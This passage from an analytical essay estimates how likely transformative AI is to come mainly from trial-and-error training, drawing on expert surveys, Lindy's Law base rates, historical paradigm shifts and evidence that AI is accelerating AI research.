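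Even evidence that both sides accept can be interpreted in different ways. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, but this can result from how the test is scored. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and has the same chance of getting each digit right. If that chance is 80%, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. This rises to 60% when the chance per digit is 95%, and to 90% when it is 99%. Scoring only complete answers can therefore make steady progress on each digit look like a sudden jump. As Sarma and colleagues point out, this weakens claims about sudden jumps but fits the view that scale brings predictable gains.

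Most of the sceptics' proposed remedies involve training. Sarma and colleagues call people "paradigm shift advocates" if they expect AGI within decades but think it needs more than scaling. These advocates, who include LeCun and, at the more sceptical end, Marcus, still expect deep learning to be part of the path to AGI. A shortage of text might even make trial and error in the narrow sense more important, because in reward learning a model learns from its own attempts. The main exception among these remedies is the proposal to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which would count against the forecast if the hand-written part supplied most of the ability.

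Sarma and colleagues think the best test will be whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle tasks unlike any they have seen. The result would be strong evidence about scaling but much weaker evidence about Karnofsky's forecast, because if those models did poorly, researchers would probably look first for a better way to train models.

### Newer surveys ask about dates

The largest recent surveys are mostly about when AGI will arrive, not how. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026, which included a question about what might enable or block AGI by 2040. That question is closer to the subject of method, but the report's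 headline results are about dates and effects.

On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would be at least comparable to agriculture's by 2040. This is roughly the chance that the condition in Karnofsky's forecast will be met, although the industrial revolution might be a lower bar. The institute counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039.

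LEAP's earlier *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of this by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. The experts' written reasons touched on method: some thought language models would be enough, and others thought it would take entirely new architectures.

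Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, in November 2026. This is the nearest thing to a resolved case in any of these surveys, and it went against the experts who doubted that language models could do it. But it is only one case, from a field where checking an answer is unusually easy.

### How far to trust the answers

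Small changes in wording can have very large effects on survey answers. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2047. When the question was when all human labour could be automated, the date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues point out that these dates are 69 years apart, though the milestones sound similar. Answers to questions about whether AI will use "current approaches" or be "based on" deep learning are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

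Long questions also confuse people. A critic who writes as titotal argued that respondents had probably misread one complicated LEAP question, and recommended asking them directly how likely a given amount of progress was. The LEAP team clarified the wording but maintained that its main findings held. The 2026 AGI question is similarly complicated because respondents must predict whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 should give a later date if they think the other panellists will be slow to admit it.

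Forecasting sites have good records on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to an event like AGI. Sarma and colleagues also warn that distant questions attract few bets, which makes their prices easy to move. Manifold's bettors risk only play money, so they lose little by being wrong.

Some of these questions have no deadline, which probably biases the results against Karnofsky's forecast, since it covers only the next 10 to 20 years. The sooner transformative AI arrives, the less time another method has to overtake trial-and-error training. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2046 and a 60% chance of arriving later. They think there is a 95% chance that it will be built by trial-and-error training if it arrives by 2046, but only a 70% chance if it arrives later. They would answer a question about the first AGI, with no deadline, with 0.4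 × 95% + 0.6 × 70%, or 80%. That is 15 points below their answer to a question with Karnofsky's deadline.

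## Estimating the odds from base rates and the time limit

Another way to estimate Karnofsky's odds is to start from how long AI methods have lasted. We need to estimate the chance that something replaces deep learning within 10 or 20 years, and the chance that the replacement doesn't learn by trial and error. Here "trial and error" has its middle sense unless stated otherwise, and a "new paradigm" is a change at least as large as the arrival of deep learning.

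### How long deep learning might last

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how soon AI might get a new paradigm. He was responding to people who think that language models can't become AGI and conclude that AGI must be far off. He listed the landmarks on the way to today's models, including the first neural networks in the 1950s, deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. If language models can't become AGI, he argued, the wait for AGI depends on how far back the field went wrong. If the mistake was the transformer, researchers need an idea as big as the transformer, but if it was deep learning, they need a bigger one, and those come along less often.

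To turn this into dates, Alexander uses *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. He explains the reasoning with geysers in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from the same month. A visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect to see it erupt within the hour, because that would mean having arrived at the very end of an enormous cycle. If it last erupted 10 minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

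A short argument gives the exact odds. Suppose a paradigm is *a* years old and will last *T* years in total. Somebody who looks at it at a random moment in its life is as likely to find it a tenth of the way through as halfway or nine tenths, so the fraction a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The paradigm lasts *t* more years if T is greater than a + t, or in other words if a/T is less than a/(a + t). The probability of that is:

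P(lasts t more years) = a/(a + t)

If t equals a, the probability is 50%, so a paradigm's age is also the median forecast of its remaining life. (The average is infinite, because the formula leaves some chance of extremely long lives.)

Deep learning was 16 years old in 2026. Its chance of lasting 10 more years is 16/26, or 62%, and its chance of lasting 20 more is 16/36, or 44%. The few results Alexander gives match this formula. He gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as deep learning within five years, and the same chance of one as big as the transformer within three.

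The rule's weak point is its assumption that we are observing deep learning at a random moment in its life. People ask how long deep learning will last because it is booming, so 2026 is hardly a random year. Alexander recommends the rule only as a default for people who don't understand the process behind a trend, and he admits that he doesn't know what the assumed spread of lifespans would mean for AI. He also expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. We know a good deal about deep learning and its rivals, so other evidence should be able to change the rule's first guess substantially.

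### From a new paradigm to a different method

A new paradigm wouldn't make Karnofsky wrong if developers built it by trial and error too. Let q be the chance that a new paradigm gets its abilities mainly in some other way. Multiplying q by the chance of a new paradigm gives a rough figure for the risk to the forecast:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new paradigm | 38% | 56% |
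| Chance of one without trial and error, if q is 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Chance of one without trial and error, if q is 30% | 12% | 17% |

Within the model, the last two rows are upper bounds, because they include paradigms that arrive too late to matter. A new paradigm would prove the forecast wrong only if it arrived before transformative AI and then produced it. If transformative AI arrives within 20 years and is equally likely to come at any point in that time, the chance that a new paradigm arrives first is 35% on average, not 56%.

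The new paradigm would also need time to mature. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and a delay of that length lowers the 35% to 22%. With a q of 30%, including the order of arrival lowers the risk to the forecast from 17% to 11%, and including the delay as well lowers it to 7%. Alexander expects a shorter delay next time, because most of those five years went on scaling up and companies have already built the large data centres that a new method would need.

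The bounds assume that deep learning could produce transformative AI, but many critics of language models reject that assumption. If it can't, the chance that transformative AI came from a new paradigm, given that it has arrived, is 100%, and the risk to the forecast is q. Somebody who is certain that deep learning can't produce transformative AI can therefore ignore Lindy's Law and estimate only q.

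The forecast applies only if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, which is less likely if deep learning is a dead end. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that it is. They give transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving in time if deep learning is good enough, but only 20% if it isn't, because somebody would have to find a new paradigm first. Out of 100 futures, transformative AI then arrives on time in 30 where deep learning was good enough and in 10 where it wasn't. The chance that deep learning was a dead end therefore falls from 50% to 25% once transformative AI has arrived on time.

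The estimate also depends on the starting date. Statistical methods were replacing written rules in speech recognition by about 1990. If the paradigm began then, it is 36 years old, and the chance of a new one is 22% within 10 years and 36% within 20. With the same values of q, the risk over 20 years drops to 4% or 11%.

But q should change to nearly 100%, because the paradigm that began around 1990 was learning from data in general, and its replacement would almost by definition not learn from data. The risk over 20 years is then as high as 36%. It falls to 20% if the new paradigm has to arrive before transformative AI, and to 12% if it also needs five years to mature. This version of the argument is the least favourable to Karnofsky, and it still leaves his forecast more likely than not. It is also the crudest, because it uses no information about what the replacement might be.

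### What could justify a value of q

One way to estimate q is from earlier shifts. There have been two large ones since the 1980s, first to statistical methods and then to deep learning, and both were to methods that learn. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of handling very small samples, adds one imaginary case of each kind, learning and non-learning. That makes one non-learning case out of four, so q is 25%. If the transformer and the reward-trained reasoning models also count as shifts, all four shifts were to methods that learn, and q falls to 17%.

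The choice of starting point favors learning, though, because it leaves out a shift around 1970, when researchers and their funders turned away from early neural networks and towards symbolic AI. Adding that shift to the two large ones raises q to 40%, and adding it to all four raises q to 29%. The estimate ranges from 17% to 40% depending on what counts as a shift, so this method doesn't establish much, except that history alone can't justify a q of 1%.

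The candidates for the next paradigm are more informative. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer. The first claim is weak evidence about q, because an emulated brain would also be a neural network, yet nobody would have trained it. The second claim is more relevant because it concerns how the network acquires its knowledge.

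*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, speculates about what a real paradigm shift could involve. It mentions networks whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, chips modelled on the brain, analog computing, and systems that start with reward learning instead of prediction. All of these still need training, and starting with reward learning would be trial and error even in the narrow sense. The report also mentions explicit models of how the world works. People could in principle write such a model by hand, but the examples it discusses are learned.

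The best-funded challengers to language models, including LeCun's and Silver's companies, are also building systems that learn, while the routes that involve no training are further from a general system. That suggests a q well below 25%. But q shouldn't be much lower than that, mainly because the next paradigm may be something nobody has proposed. Any list of candidates also comes from researchers who have mostly spent their careers on deep learning and may overlook other approaches.

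A q of about 10% therefore seems more reasonable than 30%, although this is a judgement. q would be somewhat lower if trial and error were defined broadly, because a paradigm based on searching for readable programs would then count in the forecast's favour.

The calculation fails for the narrow sense, because deep learning could last another century without most of its abilities coming from reward learning. Genewein and colleagues write that over the past year the later stages of training, which often consist of artificial tasks for reward learning and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computing power as general prediction training, or more. This makes the narrow version of the forecast more plausible than the 2025 figures did, but the later stages include imitation as well as reward learning.

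### Whether a short window favours current methods

Whether a nearer deadline helps the method that is already ahead depends on why the rival method is behind.

Suppose current methods have a 4% chance of producing transformative AI in any given year, and a rival approach has a 1% chance. Whenever transformative AI arrives, it is then four times as likely to have come from current methods as from the rival. A longer window makes an arrival more likely, but the chance that it came from current methods is 80% whether the window is 10, 20 or 50 years.

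The time limit does matter if the rival approach needs groundwork. Suppose each approach has a 5% chance per year of producing transformative AI, but the rival can't start until 15 years from now. Out of 1,000 possible futures, current methods succeed in about 537 during those 15 years. In the next five years, each approach succeeds first in about 93 more. By year 20, transformative AI has arrived in about 723 futures, and current methods produced it in 630 of them, or 87%.

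| Window | Current methods' share if both start now | Their share if the rival starts after year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 100% |
| 20 years | 50% | 87% |
| 50 years | 50% | 77% |

Most routes without trial and error need a lot of groundwork first. Brain emulation needs recordings and maps that don't exist yet, and a fully specified design would need a much better mathematical description of the world. A limit of 10 to 20 years is an obstacle for these routes, but much less of one for a new idea that somebody could have next week and test on existing computers. Byrnes's undiscovered learning method might be such an idea, but it would still count as trial and error.

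The example also shows that the effect can be modest. Extending the window from 20 years to 50 lowers the odds for current methods by only ten points, because in most futures they produce transformative AI before the rival method gets started. The effect would be larger if current methods stopped improving, because the longer window would then mostly add years in which only the rival was making progress.

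### When AI does the research

All these calculations assume that research continues at roughly its past pace, an assumption that began to look doubtful in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results, which showed Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

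The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for its conclusions. Still, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

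Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power, and AI has mainly sped up the improvement of algorithms. She therefore estimates that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before.

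Better algorithms require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so doubling progress with the same computing power takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to ten times as much work.

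A simple way to include faster research in the survival formula is to count each calendar year as more than one year of research. If research goes twice as fast, 20 years count as 40, and deep learning's chance of surviving them falls from 44% to 16/56, or 29%. The risk to the forecast rises from 6% to 7% if q is 10%, and from 17% to 21% if q is 30%. If research went ten times as fast, deep learning would almost certainly be replaced, but the risk would only reach 9% or 28%, because the risk from one replacement can't exceed q, however soon it comes. Very fast research could bring several new paradigms, each of which might not learn by trial and error, but transformative AI might well arrive before the second.

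Faster research also brings forward transformative AI built by current methods. In the two-route example, if everything happened twice as fast, including the rival's groundwork, 20 years would be like 40 at the original pace, and current methods' share would fall from 87% to about 78%. But if AI doubled both routes' yearly chances and the groundwork still took 15 years, current methods' share would rise to 93%. The second case fits brain emulation better, because faster programming doesn't shorten experiments on living animals. Verified software is closer to the first, since AI can make writing proofs enormously faster.

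### What AI researchers work on

So far, AI agents mostly help to train networks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use these agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents now complete 46% of several-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

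These are useful jobs within deep learning, where small improvements can add up to a lot. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match the network that won ImageNet in 2012 has fallen about threefold every year. They credit such gains largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Kaplan's claim that algorithms have driven most recent progress fits this pattern. An agent that can run thousands of experiments is well suited to finding small changes, because each one quickly shows up in a score.

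New paradigms may be harder for such agents to find. Neural networks did worse than competing methods at many tasks for decades before overtaking them, and a search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. On the other hand, AI could make it easy to test strange ideas that no person would spend a year on. METR's measurements can't show which effect is larger, because they track how fast models improve, not how much they differ from earlier ones.

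AI might also write explicit designs instead of training systems. It can already produce ordinary software on a huge scale. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is far faster than Cyc's staff could write rules, and it weakens the old objection that writing a mind by hand would take too much labour.

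Translation is easier, however, because the original program specifies what the new one must do, and nobody has an original for a program that does science. If a trained system that could already do science wrote that program, it would come too late to be the first transformative AI. The forecast would be more likely to be wrong if weaker models could build a program that does science from parts simple enough for them to write and test. The best ARC-AGI-3 systems do something like this for small games by writing a program for each game's rules. But those games give quick and clear feedback, which most scientific questions do not.

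### Whether a stall has to come first

Alexander also thinks the leading companies have no reason to gamble on a new paradigm, because language models still improve with scale. In his view, new paradigms have mattered in the past because they let scaling continue after an older method stopped turning more resources into better results. If progress did stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out proposals they already have, before progress resumes from where it stopped.

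Genewein and colleagues make a weaker version of the claim. They distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm, such as better memory or the ability to keep learning after release, from shifts to completely new architectures or ways of training. Large research communities are already working on evolutions, some of which will be necessary for human-level AI. They think shifts are likely to come in response to a limit on what evolutions can achieve, and companies may pursue shifts more intensely if scaling reaches a limit. They consider the details of any shift nearly impossible to predict.

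Some researchers look for new methods before the current one stalls, so the claim that nobody does is too strong. The Decoder reports that a growing number of AI researchers see language models as a dead end and are already pushing for new architectures. LeCun and Silver also found investors while language models were still improving. Earlier, researchers worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field preferred other methods. Alexander can accept all this because he assumes that proposals already exist when the stall comes. His argument is about when the largest companies will commit their computing power to one.

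His "few months" is harder to accept. Convolutional networks took more than 20 years to become practical, and another proposal that has only worked in small tests could also need something that doesn't exist yet. There may also be no clear moment when progress stalls. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips multiply the available computing power by 1.5 each year, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of about 11. If spending stopped growing tomorrow, the other two would still multiply effective computing power by 4.5 a year. Companies could easily see this as a slowdown and carry on as before.

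If a stall does trigger the search, a company with several hundred thousand processors and disappointing results will want something it can run on those processors at once. A new learning method can use them immediately, whereas hand-written rules and brain emulation gain little from extra computing power. This is a reason to choose q from the lower end of the range, at least for paradigms that start inside today's leading companies.
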